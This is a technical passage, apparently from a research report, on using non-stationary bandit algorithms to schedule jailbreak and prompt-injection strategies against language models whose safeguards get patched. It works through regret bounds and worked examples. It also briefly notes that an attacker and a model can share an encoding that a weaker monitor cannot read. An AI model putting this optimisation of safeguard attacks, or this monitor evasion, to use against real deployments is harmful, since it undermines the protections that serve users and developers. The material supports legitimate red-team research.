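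In bandit theory, a simultaneous drop in the success rates of 70 strategies counts as one change point, just as a drop for a single strategy does. But a standard planner learns about each strategy separately, so it may have to detect the drop 70 times.

### Can success rates rise?

Attack success rates can rise when a developer replaces a model, because a more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack. Google DeepMind has run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and Shi and colleagues found that versions better at following instructions were occasionally easier to attack. UK AISI found almost no relationship between capability and robustness in data from a public attack competition ($R^2 = 0.097$). It also notes that an upgrade can create a weakness if the new model can read an encoding that an older, weaker monitor can't, because the attacker and the model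 can then communicate without the monitor detecting it.

An update can also remove an earlier protection. On the calendar task, tree search succeeded 10.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the added warning. Against the retrained Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time without the warning and 6.2 percent with it. A developer who switched to Gemini 2.5 and dropped the warning, trusting the new training, would have raised this attack's success rate almost ninefold.

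Developers sometimes loosen filters on purpose, which could let old jailbreaks work again. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but did not report whether any old jailbreaks began to work again.

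A rise in a strategy's success rate is harder for a planner to detect than a fall. The planner gets a run of failures and can respond if the strategy it uses most stops working, but it gets no evidence that a strategy it stopped using now works until it tries that strategy again. Thompson sampling and UCB1 rarely retry a strategy after many failures, so a reopened weakness could go unused for a long time.

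New strategies can raise the best available success rate even when the target hasn't changed. For example, OpenAI found new threats that could break existing models as it trained stronger automated attackers. A planner with a fixed list of strategies would miss this increase.

### How many patches fall within one run?

Developers have disclosed enough about their patching to show that a hosted target can change every few weeks, but not enough to give a reliable rate. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. Anthropic suspended access three days later because of a US export-control order, restored it on July 1 with the new cybersecurity classifier, and announced the looser biology classifier on August 7. It therefore announced two changes to the safeguards in about two months, tightening them for cybersecurity and loosening them for biology.

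Testing and patching can go faster before a launch. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. The teams met about once a week, and the testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to software fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of classifiers. OpenAI does not say how many separate updates resulted, but a planner running throughout would probably have faced several.

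In its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic allows for some that exploit a basic capability of the model and would take a long time to patch. Open-weight models are the extreme case, since a developer cannot patch copies that other people are already running. Most of the planner experiments so far use a fixed target, which is realistic for these models.

Outsiders often learn of a patch late, if at all. Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting successful prompt injections within days of the launch of OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025. OpenAI had systems for blocking attack campaigns quickly, so some attacks may have stopped working without any announcement. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a retrained model that every Atlas user already had. OpenAI had updated the model after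 its own automated attacker found a class of successful attacks. OpenAI's internal red team could have recorded the change the day it happened, but an outside team would have had to infer it from falling success rates.

Some safeguards can be detected from a single attempt. When the cybersecurity classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A red team needs to record these notices. Otherwise, its judge will score some of Opus 4.8's answers as if they came from Fable 5, and the planner will learn a mixture of two models' weaknesses.

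Bandit theory measures time in attempts, so what matters is the number of attempts a red team can make between patches. If the target changes every two weeks, a red team that makes 20 careful attempts a day has 280 between patches, or four for each of 70 strategies. A run of 400 attempts would take 20 days and cross at least one patch. An automated system making 10,000 attempts a day has 140,000 between patches and can finish most runs within a single patch interval. Its main decision is how much of the old record to keep when it starts the next run.

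## How do sliding-window and discounted UCB forget old results?

Sliding-window UCB ignores every result older than a set number of attempts, while discounted UCB gives each result less weight as it ages. Otherwise, both work much like UCB1. They stop choosing a patched strategy much sooner than a planner that averages all its results, but they keep using attempts to relearn success rates that may not have changed.

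Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced discounted UCB in *Discounted UCB* (2006) as a change to UCB1-tuned, a variant of UCB1 that gives a smaller bonus to strategies whose results vary little. Garivier and Moulines analysed a version with a simpler bonus and added sliding-window UCB in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008), later published as *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011). In their simulations, both rules did significantly better than EXP3.S, a version of EXP3 for problems in which the best option changes.

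### The two rules

Suppose the planner has made $t$ attempts. Let $a_s$ be the strategy it used at attempt $s$ and $x_s$ the result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In sliding-window UCB with a window of $\tau$ attempts, the count and average for strategy $i$ are

$$n_i = \sum_{s=\max(1,\,t-\tau+1)}^{t} \mathbf{1}\{a_s=i\}, \qquad \hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{s=\max(1,\,t-\tau+1)}^{t} x_s\,\mathbf{1}\{a_s=i\}.$$

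The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{a_s=i\}$ equals 1 if attempt $s$ used strategy $i$ and 0 if it did not, so $n_i$ is just the number of recent attempts with that strategy. The planner then picks the strategy with the highest value of

$$\text{score}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln \min(t,\tau)}{n_i}},$$

where $\xi$ sets how much it explores. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, set $\xi$ to 2, which gives the UCB1 bonus with the logarithm capped at the length of the window.

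The window covers the last $\tau$ attempts across all strategies, not the last $\tau$ with each one. If the planner stops using translation, its translation results drop out one by one, $n_i$ falls and the bonus rises. Once the last result is gone, the planner has no average for translation and the formula divides by zero. The standard rule then sets the score to infinity, so the planner must try translation again straight away. Without this rule, a strategy that had left the window could never return, and the planner would miss any weakness to it that a later update reopened.

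Discounted UCB replaces the window with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on:

$$N_i = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-s}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_s=i\}, \qquad \hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{s=1}^{t} \gamma^{t-s}x_s\,\mathbf{1}\{a_s=i\}.$$

The score is

$$\text{score}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln N}{N_i}},$$

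where $N$ is the sum of the discounted counts of all strategies. When the planner leaves a strategy alone, its discounted successes and its discounted count shrink by the same factor. The average therefore stays where it was while the bonus grows. The count never reaches zero, so this rule has no forced retry, but the growing bonus eventually has the same effect.

### How long should the memory be?

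For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines recommend

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{Y}{T}}, \qquad \tau = 2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln T}{Y}},$$

where $T$ is the total number of attempts and $Y$ is the number of change points. More patches call for a shorter memory.

For a red team with seven strategies, 2,000 attempts and four patches, each of which changes at least one success rate, the discount $\gamma$ is $1 - 0.25 \times \sqrt{4/2000}$, or about 0.989. A result loses half its weight in about 62 attempts, and all past results together never count for more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 89, fresh attempts. The sliding window is $2\sqrt{2000 \times 7.60/4}$, or about 123 attempts.

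The red team has to choose these settings before the run, when it can only guess how many patches will come. The formulas use the square root of that number, so a guess four times too high only halves the memory.

| Change points in 2,000 attempts | Discount | Memory of discounted UCB | Window | Window per strategy, if shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 179 | 247 | 35 |
| 4 | 0.989 | 89 | 123 | 18 |
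| 16 | 0.978 | 45 | 62 | 9 |

A more serious problem for red teams is that the formulas don't depend on the number of strategies. With the 70 strategies that Shukla and colleagues tested, a window of 123 would hold fewer than two results per strategy on average. The planner would use nearly all its attempts to retry strategies whose results had just left the window.

Garivier and Moulines derived the formulas from their bounds on dynamic regret, so the resulting settings may not be the best for a short run. In simulations for *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023), sliding-window rules performed well when the window roughly matched the pace of change. With a patch every 400 attempts, that suggests a window of several hundred attempts.

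### Recovering from one patch

Suppose role play has succeeded in 180 of 300 attempts, or 60 percent, when a patch cuts its true success rate to 10 percent. The next best strategy, translation, still works 40 percent of the time. If we ignore exploration bonuses, chance and attempts on other strategies, the planner switches to translation when its average for role play falls to 40 percent.

With a plain average over the whole record, $m$ further attempts bring $0.1m$ successes, so the switch comes when

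$$\frac{180+0.1m}{300+m}=0.4.$$

This gives $60 = 0.3m$, or 200 further attempts.

With a window of 123, the planner starts with a window full of role play at 60 percent. Each new attempt pushes out an old result worth 0.6 on average and adds one worth 0.1. The average after $m$ attempts is therefore

$$0.6-\frac{0.5m}{123},$$

which falls to 0.4 after about 49 attempts.

With the discount, results from before the patch hold a share $\gamma^m$ of the total weight after $m$ new attempts. The planner switches when

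$$0.6\gamma^m+0.1(1-\gamma^m)=0.4,$$

so $\gamma^m = 0.6$ and $m = \ln 0.6/\ln 0.98882$, or about 45. (This treats the earlier record as endless. Counting only the 300 real attempts brings the answer down to 44.)

After the patch, each role-play attempt yields 0.3 fewer successes on average than a translation attempt. The plain average therefore loses about 60 successes before it switches to translation, compared with 15 for the sliding window and 14 for discounting.

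Forgetting helps more as the record gets longer. At these rates, the plain average requires two more attempts for every three made before the patch, so a planner with 1,200 old attempts on role play would need 800 more. With the sliding window the planner would still need 49, and with discounting 45.

Old failures also delay the discovery of a reopened weakness. Suppose historical framing has failed 50 times in a row when an update raises its success rate to 70 percent. A plain average would need about 67 further attempts to reach 40 percent, and UCB1 would be slow to make them. With a sliding window, all 50 failures drop out within 123 attempts.

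Bonuses usually shorten the delay after a patch, because a neglected strategy has a larger bonus than the current favourite. But Mendelson and Tadmor constructed a case in which ordinary UCB never finds the new best strategy. In their example, every strategy fails for a while. Then one starts to earn the full reward on every attempt, and the others start to earn a smaller reward. If the planner tries one of the others next, that strategy's average rises fast enough to keep its score the highest for the rest of the run. Their result implies an expected loss of more than 500 successes with seven strategies and 2,000 attempts. The rewards in this example are not random, so red teams are unlikely to encounter this exact case.

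### The price when nothing changes

A planner that forgets has to keep testing strategies that earlier results showed to be bad. For example, suppose no patch comes, and of the seven strategies, the best succeeds 60 percent of the time, the second best 40 percent and the other five 10 percent each. Each pick lowers a strategy's bonus, so over time the scores become roughly equal. With a window of 123 and $\xi = 2$, all seven scores are about 1.05 when the window holds about 47 attempts with the best strategy, 23 with the second best and between 10 and 11 with each of the other five.

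The planner can't reduce its exploration any further, because its window never gets longer. Under UCB1, the counts keep growing and the bonuses shrink. The table gives rough figures for the whole run, calculated in the same way and ignoring random variation. For discounted UCB, it uses $\xi = 2/3$, as *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Qi, Wang and Zhu, 2023) does in its experiments.

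| Rule | Share of attempts on the best strategy | Successes lost in 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 81% | 140 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 38% | 500 |
| Discounted UCB | 31% | 580 |
| Uniform choice | 14% | 770 |

Both forgetting rules lose more than three times as many successes as UCB1 on a target that never changes. Even if one strategy always worked and the other six never did, sliding-window UCB with these settings would use the six failing strategies in more than a quarter of its attempts.

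Lengthening the window to 400 attempts reduces this loss to about 350, but a planner with a window full of role play would then need 160 attempts to abandon it after the patch described above. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that no window length gives sliding-window UCB the best possible growth of regret, because shorter windows waste more attempts on relearning and longer ones keep misleading results.

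A smaller bonus also reduces the loss. With $\xi$ at 0.5 and a window of 123, sliding-window UCB loses about 270 successes, but UCB1 with an equally reduced bonus loses only about 45.

The value of forgetting in a run of 2,000 attempts therefore depends on what the patches do. In the recovery example, the window saved 45 successes compared with the plain average. Four such patches would save 180, only half of the extra 360 successes lost to relearning with $\xi = 2$. This comparison is crude, because the recovery calculation left out the bonuses and a patch late in the run could affect a strategy with a much longer record. Even so, forgetting old results won't necessarily make a planner do better.

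### Thompson sampling with a limited memory

Thompson sampling can forget in the same two ways. In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) keep discounted totals of successes $S$ and failures $F$ for each strategy. After every attempt, the planner multiplies all the totals by $\gamma$ and adds the new result to the matching total for the strategy that produced it. It then uses these totals as in ordinary Thompson sampling.

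When the planner isn't using a strategy, discounting widens the strategy's distribution but barely changes its average. A strategy that has failed 16 times and never succeeded has the distribution Beta(1, 17), so the chance that its next draw exceeds 0.5 is less than 1 in 100,000. With the discount from the running example, 123 attempts with other strategies reduce the 16 failures to the equivalent of 4, and the chance rises to 3 percent. After 185 attempts it is 12.5 percent. The planner will therefore retry the strategy before long, but without the abruptness of sliding-window UCB.

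The discount applies to every strategy, whereas an earlier method, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, discounted only the strategy that the planner had just used. Raj and Kalyani point out that the earlier method performs poorly when the old favourite stays the same and a neglected strategy improves, because nothing prompts the planner to try other strategies. This happens on a patched target when an update reopens an old weakness while the current favourite keeps working.

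In the sliding-window version, the planner counts successes and failures only in the last $\tau$ attempts. A strategy with no results in the window goes back to Beta(1, 1), so the planner treats it as untried. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò analysed this version in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) and corrected errors in an earlier analysis from 2020. They also simulated ten strategies over 50,000 attempts, during which the best strategy changed three times. Plain Thompson sampling did best until the first change, since it was the only method using the whole record. The sliding-window version overtook it soon afterwards, and most of the sliding-window methods had done so by the end.

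Window length mattered here too. Fiandri and colleagues got the lowest regret for this version with the theoretically recommended window of about 2,900 attempts. A window of about 9 attempts, fewer than the number of strategies, made the planner explore far too much.

Qi and colleagues compared sliding windows with discounting over 100,000 attempts, drawing new success rates for every strategy at each change point. Their discounted Thompson sampling, which draws from normal distributions, performed almost the same as sliding-window Thompson sampling. With many strategies, both did well, but discounted UCB kept losing successes at a nearly constant rate.

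One likely reason is the size of the UCB bonus. After one success in 11 recent attempts, sliding-window UCB with $\xi = 2$ and a window of 123 adds more than 0.9 to a strategy's average. Thompson sampling draws from Beta(2, 11), which has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it rarely draws a success rate as high as 60 percent for such a strategy. Thompson sampling therefore looks like the better starting point for a red team with dozens of strategies, but these simulations had thousands of attempts between changes, while the running example has 400.

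In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a planner uses discounted UCB to choose between reward schemes for AI agents that are still training. It discounts old results because the agents' response to the same scheme changes over time.

The analysis by Fiandri and colleagues also covers success rates that drift between patches, as those on a commercial model may. The rates can vary as long as the best strategy's lowest rate in the window is above every other strategy's highest. If role play varies between 50 and 60 percent and translation between 20 and 30, the old results still show which strategy is best. After a patch that changes the strategies' order, the old results may mislead the planner until they have all left the window. With four such patches and a window of 123 attempts, that could affect up to 492 of the 2,000 attempts.

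## What do the regret guarantees promise at the scale of a real red-team?

For a red team with seven strategies, 2,000 attempts and four patches, the regret bounds for sliding-window and discounted UCB guarantee nothing. The better bound allows the planner to use a single poor strategy about 5,600 times, more than twice the number of attempts in the run. A useful bound would require at least thousands of attempts between patches. The planners may still work well at this scale, but only simulations and experiments can show that.

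### Dynamic regret and the two bounds

The guarantees concern dynamic regret, which compares the planner with whichever strategy is best at each attempt:

$$R_{\text{dyn}}(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\mu_t^*-\mu_t(a_t)\bigr)\right], \qquad \mu_t^*=\max_i \mu_t(i).$$

Here $\mu_t(i)$ is the true success rate of strategy $i$ at attempt $t$, and $a_t$ is the strategy the planner used. Suppose role play works 60 percent of the time for 1,000 attempts and 10 percent of the time for the next 1,000, while translation works 40 percent of the time throughout. Translation is the best single strategy, with 800 expected successes. A planner that always uses it has no static regret, but its dynamic regret is 200, because switching from role play to translation after the first 1,000 attempts would have given 1,000 expected successes.

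Garivier and Moulines proved that, for a given set of gaps between strategies, dynamic regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{TY}\,\log T$ for discounted UCB and $\sqrt{TY\log T}$ for sliding-window UCB, where $Y$ is the number of change points. Several conditions apply:

- Each result is an independent draw, and success rates stay constant between change points.
- The change points depend neither on the planner's choices nor on the results. A developer who patches whatever has just succeeded breaks this condition.
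- The red team knows $T$ and $Y$ in advance and uses them to set the window or the discount.
- The exploration setting $\xi$ is above 1/2 (and, for discounted UCB, below 1).

If a developer patches at a steady pace, $Y$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does $\sqrt{TY}$. Under these rates, the average loss per attempt then never shrinks towards zero, however long the run. Making more attempts between patches does reduce it.

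The regret formulas leave out constant factors, and over only 2,000 attempts those constants determine whether the bounds are useful. Without them, the red team's numbers give regret bounds of about 680 for discounted UCB and 250 for sliding-window UCB, which would be quite good.

### What the full bound adds up

Garivier and Moulines count how often the planner uses a strategy while a better one is available. For sliding-window UCB with a window of $\tau$ attempts, their bound on this number for strategy $i$ is

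$$\frac{4\xi}{\Delta_i^2}\left\lceil\frac{T}{\tau}\right\rceil\ln\tau \;+\; \tau Y \;+\; \frac{2T}{\tau}\left\lceil\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left(1+4\sqrt{1-1/(2\xi)}\right)}\right\rceil \;+\; (\ln\tau)^2.$$

The brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up. The gap $\Delta_i$ is the smallest difference between strategy $i$ and the best strategy over the times when $i$ is not the best.

The first term is the regret from exploring. As in the proof for UCB1, the planner is unlikely to choose a poor strategy once its bonus is at most half the gap. This takes $4\xi\ln\tau/\Delta_i^2$ results from that strategy, and because the window discards old results, the planner may have to collect that many again in every window.

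The second term accounts for regret from stale results. For $\tau$ attempts after a change point, the window still holds results from before the change, and the proof simply assumes the planner chooses badly on all of them. The last two terms account for regret when chance makes a poor strategy look good or the best one look bad.

Ignoring constants, the regret from exploring equals the regret from stale results when $\tau$ is $\sqrt{T\log T/Y}$. Each is then $\sqrt{TY\log T}$, which gives the rate. Discounted UCB has an extra logarithmic factor partly because it never fully drops an old result, so the proof has to allow time for old results to lose nearly all their weight.

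### The bound for 2,000 attempts

The recommended window for four patches in 2,000 attempts is 123. Garivier and Moulines used $\xi = 0.6$ in their simulations, close to the lowest value the theorem allows. The bound below is for a strategy that is 20 percentage points worse than the best.

| Part of the bound | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Exploring | 4,908 |
| Stale results | 492 |
| Bad luck | 186 |
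| Total | 5,586 |

Exploring makes up most of the total because the window holds too few results. To bring the bonus down to half the gap, or 0.1, the planner needs 289 results from that one strategy, but the window holds only 123 from all seven. If the strategies share it equally, each has about 18 results and a bonus of about 0.4, which is larger than most gaps between strategies.

Changing the window doesn't make the bound useful, because its lowest value, at a window of 400, is about 3,500. For discounted UCB, the constants in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* give a bound of about 70,000 attempts with a single poor strategy. That proof also counts about 388 attempts after each patch as lost, out of only 400 between patches.

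The bound is very sensitive to the smallest gap. If a patch leaves two strategies one percentage point apart, even briefly, the sliding-window bound for the worse one rises to about 2 million. Confusing two such strategies does the red team almost no harm, but the bound is calculated as if the gap had been that small all along.

The table shows how many attempts would make the bound informative, still assuming four patches, a gap of 0.2 and the recommended window. The last column adds up the bounds for all seven strategies, since patches can make any of them the wrong choice at some point. A figure above 100 percent is uninformative, because no planner can make more bad choices than attempts.

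| Attempts between patches | Total attempts | Window | Bound for one poor strategy, as share of all attempts | Bound for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2,000 | 123 | 279% | 1,955% |
| 3,600 | 18,000 | 420 | 99% | 696% |
| 140,000 | 700,000 | 3,069 | 18% | 127% |
| 240,000 | 1,200,000 | 4,098 | 14% | 98% |

The bound for a single strategy doesn't rule out any outcome until there are about 3,600 attempts between patches, nine times as many as in the example. The bound for the whole planner needs more than 200,000, so even an automated system that makes 140,000 gets no guarantee from it. Choosing the window to minimise the bound would lower that requirement to about 90,000. The automated system could then get a very weak guarantee, but a team of people attacking by hand still could not make enough attempts to get one.

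### Why no planner can promise much more

A better proof might shrink the constants, but Garivier and Moulines also showed that no planner can avoid regret that grows on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ once success rates can change. Their argument considers a strategy that the planner has stopped trying.

Suppose role play works 50 percent of the time and historical framing 30 percent. Over 2,000 attempts, a planner that strongly favors role play tries historical framing only 20 times, which loses it 4 successes. If an update then raises historical framing to 70 percent for 200 attempts, the planner tries it about twice in that period, too few times to detect the change, and loses about 40 successes.

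A more cautious planner tries historical framing 200 times. It loses 40 successes if nothing changes, but about 20 of its tries would fall within the same 200-attempt improvement, so it would probably notice. The improvement would have to end within about 20 attempts for this planner to miss it, and the planner would then lose only about 4 successes. For both planners, the loss when nothing changes multiplied by the loss from missing an improvement is 160.

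The theorem turns this into a general rule. If a planner's regret is $R$ when nothing changes, then there is a problem with just two change points on which its regret is at least

$$C\,\frac{T}{R},$$

where $C$ depends on the success rates. UCB1 has a regret of order $\log T$ on a fixed target, so it must have a regret of at least order $T/\log T$ on some changing one, which is nearly the worst possible. The best compromise makes both losses about $\sqrt{T}$. Knowing the number of changes in advance does not remove the problem, since Auer, Ortner and Gajane give a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KYT}$ for $K$ strategies that holds even then.

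This lower bound is also weak at the scale of a red team. With the success rates above and 2,000 attempts, it only shows that a planner must lose at least about 12 successes in one of the two situations. The theory therefore allows losses anywhere from about 12 successes to all of them.

### Patches that only lower success rates

The argument applies only if a neglected strategy becomes the best one, whereas most patches make attacks less successful. The planner observes the failures if a patch weakens the strategy it uses most, and it loses nothing if the patch weakens one it has already stopped using.

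*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) studies the case in which success rates can only fall. For each strategy, its planner, RAW-UCB, calculates an upper confidence bound from the latest result, another from the latest two, and so on through all the strategy's results, then scores the strategy by the lowest bound. This is valid because if rates never rise, the average true rate over any past period is at least as high as the current rate. The planner therefore needs no window setting and no estimate of the number of patches.

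Suppose that by attempt 500, role play has succeeded in 180 of its first 300 attempts and, after a patch, in 2 of the next 20. Translation has succeeded in 40 of 100, at a steady rate. With $\alpha = 1.4$, the setting that worked best in practice for Seznec and colleagues, the last 20 results alone give role play a score of 0.57. Translation's score is 0.61, so the planner has already switched. With $\alpha = 4$, which the proof requires, role play's lowest score is 0.77 and translation's is 0.75, so the planner continues with role play.

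When success rates only fall, regret can again grow logarithmically within each period between patches, provided the gaps are not too small, but the worst case over all possible gaps is still of order $\sqrt{KYT}$. With the red team's numbers, the bound for RAW-UCB is about 2,400 lost successes in 2,000 attempts, so it still rules nothing out. The bound would become informative at about 2,850 attempts, a far smaller increase than sliding-window UCB needs.

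However, updates sometimes make an old attack strategy work again. RAW-UCB would then keep scoring that strategy low because of its old failures. Seznec and colleagues expect its worst-case regret to be nearly linear if success rates can rise. A red team could use it between major releases and retest old strategies separately whenever a new model comes out.

### Many small fixes or one large one

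Counting change points treats a tiny adjustment to a filter and a complete retraining as equally disruptive. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, proposed measuring the amount of change instead. At each attempt they take the largest change in any strategy's success rate, and they require the sum over the run to stay within a variation budget $V$:

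$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i\left|\mu_{t+1}(i)-\mu_t(i)\right|\le V.$$

The changes can be steps, a slow drift or a mixture. Besbes and colleagues proved that the best achievable worst-case regret is of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of strategies. Their algorithm reaches this rate by restarting EXP3 at fixed intervals, but it requires $V$ as an input. In simulations with two strategies and a fixed budget, its regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$.

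Two hypothetical developers each patch a target during 2,000 attempts. One makes 40 fixes that each lower one strategy's success rate by one percentage point, and the other makes a single fix that lowers a strategy's rate by 60 points. The table gives the two regret rates for seven strategies without constants or logarithms, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| | Change points $Y$ | Variation $V$ | $\sqrt{KYT}$ | $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
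|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fixes of 1 point | 40 | 0.4 | 748 | 224 |
| 1 fix of 60 points | 1 | 0.6 | 118 | 256 |

The small fixes look six times as hard to deal with as the large one when measured by the number of change points, but slightly easier when measured by the variation budget, which is the more sensible measure here. A window of 123 attempts would span two or three of the small fixes, so its averages would be out of date by at most 3 points. With 18 results per strategy, chance alone typically produces errors of about 12 points. The planner can therefore ignore the small fixes for a long time, but it has to react to the large one.

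For the large fix, the number of change points is the better measure because it accounts for the target staying the same for the rest of the run. The budget also allows harder patterns of change. In the hardest case that Besbes and colleagues construct, the change is spread over many moderate shifts, each too small to detect in time. With seven strategies, 2,000 attempts and a budget of 1, one strategy works 65 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, and a new best strategy is drawn at random about every 300 attempts. That leaves about 43 attempts per strategy to find a 15-point advantage before the next draw.

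Regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$ with a fixed number of change points, and as slowly as $T^{2/3}$ with a fixed variation budget. In *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) obtained the same two rates, up to logarithmic factors, in a harder setting where the planner has to pay other people to explore and the payments bias their feedback.

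### Does an empty guarantee mean a bad planner?

Garivier and Moulines's simulations show that a planner can work well without a useful guarantee. They ran three strategies for 10,000 attempts, with true success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and raised the third to 0.9 between attempts 3,000 and 5,000. Their bound allows about 18,000 bad choices of that third strategy, which is more than the total number of attempts. In the simulation, both forgetting rules soon concentrated on the best strategy after each change. UCB1 reacted fast when the third strategy improved, because it had kept trying a strategy that was only 10 points behind, but it took very long to return to the first strategy afterwards. So for a planner that never forgets, a fall in the best strategy's success rate, which is what a patch usually causes, can lead to more bad choices than a rise in another strategy's.

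The bound is loose in the red-team example. In the earlier case with no patches, the best strategy works 60 percent of the time and the second best 40 percent. With $\xi = 0.6$ and a window of 123, a rough calculation that ignores chance suggests the planner would use the second-best strategy about 300 times in 2,000 attempts. The bound, without its term for stale results, allows about 5,100. The proof counts uses of the second-best strategy until its bonus has fallen to half the gap in success rates, but a real planner switches as soon as another strategy has a higher score.

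The bounds are also no guide to which planner is better. The bound that Garivier and Moulines quote for EXP3.S comes to about 1,980 lost successes in this example, much lower than the total for sliding-window UCB, but sliding-window UCB performed better in their simulations.

Sometimes, though, an empty guarantee points to a real fault. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) examines MASTER, a method from *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021) that achieves the best possible regret rate without knowing the number of changes. The 2024 paper calculates that MASTER's regret bound exceeds the number of attempts in any run shorter than about $4\times10^{14}$ attempts. MASTER uses statistical tests to detect changes, but their thresholds are so strict that the tests cannot detect a change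 in runs of fewer than about 1.2 billion attempts. In simulations of 100,000 attempts, MASTER never detected a change and performed much like a planner that restarts at random.

In practice, researchers usually make the bonus smaller than the theory requires and check the result in simulation. Seznec and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 4 to 1.4, which worked well on synthetic problems and on click rates for Yahoo news articles, which fell during the evening and night. For sliding-window UCB in the example without patches, reducing $\xi$ from 0.6 to 0.1 would cut the loss from about 300 successes to about 80. The theorem doesn't apply when $\xi$ is below 1/2, but at this scale the red team loses nothing by giving up the guarantee.

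The smaller bonus, however, makes the planner slower to retry weak strategies. At $\xi = 0.6$, it tries each of the five weakest about once every 20 attempts, and at $\xi = 0.1$ only about once every 80. If an update reopened a weakness that one of these strategies targets, the planner would take about four times as long to try that strategy with the smaller bonus. A red team that expects patches only to close weaknesses can accept that delay, while one testing a new release has more reason to keep the larger bonus.

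## Is it better to detect a patch and start again?

If a red team knows when a patch ships, restarting the planner that day is better than steadily giving old results less weight. If the team has to infer the patch from its attack results, a good detector can pick up a large fall in the success rate of the planner's most-used strategy within about 30 to 70 attempts. It can miss small falls for a whole run, and it can also miss a rise in the success rate of a strategy the planner has stopped using.

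### Restarting at a known release

A developer's own red team usually knows the release date, so it can clear the planner's record and run UCB1 from scratch on each version. In the earlier example, one of the seven strategies succeeds 60 percent of the time, one 40 percent and the other five 10 percent each. If each release leaves a similar spread, the same rough calculation shows a fresh UCB1 losing about 69 successes in its first 400 attempts. Over 2,000 attempts with four releases, the total is about 340. Sliding-window UCB loses about 500, even before counting losses from stale results.

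Knowing the patch dates also helps in theory. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, derive two lower bounds on regret, one of which grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. A planner that knew exactly when the changes happened could reach both, but Huang and colleagues suspect that a planner that has to detect the changes itself cannot reach the logarithmic one. If UCB1 restarts at each patch, its guarantee applies separately to each version. With seven strategies and gaps of 20 points, that guarantee becomes informative at about 11,000 attempts per version, compared with more than 200,000 for sliding-window UCB.

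A full restart is wasteful when a release changes little. UCB1 without restarts loses about 140 successes in 2,000 attempts on a fixed target, so each unnecessary restart loses about 50. This is nearly as many as the 60 the plain average lost when a patch after 300 attempts broke the strategy it chose most often.

One compromise is to keep the old success rates as a weak prior, as if they came from only a few attempts. In Thompson sampling, a strategy with an old rate of 60 percent could start at Beta(6, 4) against the new version, which has an average of 0.6 and the weight of ten attempts. Suppose the patch has cut the true rate to 10 percent, and the first ten attempts bring one success and nine failures. Adding these to the prior gives Beta(7, 13), with an average of 0.35. If translation still works 40 percent of the time, it now looks better than the patched strategy.

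The recovery time is proportional to the weight of the prior. For a prior worth $s$ attempts, the average falls to 0.4 after $n$ new attempts, where

$$\frac{0.6s+0.1n}{s+n}=0.4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\tfrac{2}{3}s.$$

| Starting distribution | Weight in attempts | Average after 1 success in 10 | Attempts until average falls to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), a full restart | 2 | 0.17 | 1 |
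| Beta(6, 4) | 10 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Beta(30, 20) | 50 | 0.52 | 33 |
| Beta(180, 120), the full record | 300 | 0.58 | 200 |

Even a weak prior can keep the planner from finding a reopened weakness. A strategy that used to work 10 percent of the time would start at Beta(1, 9), and the chance that a draw exceeds 0.5 is only 1 in 512. It would be safer to keep a weak prior for the strategies that were working and start the others at Beta(1, 1). The planner would then try each old failure a few more times, which adds few attempts with seven strategies but many with 70.

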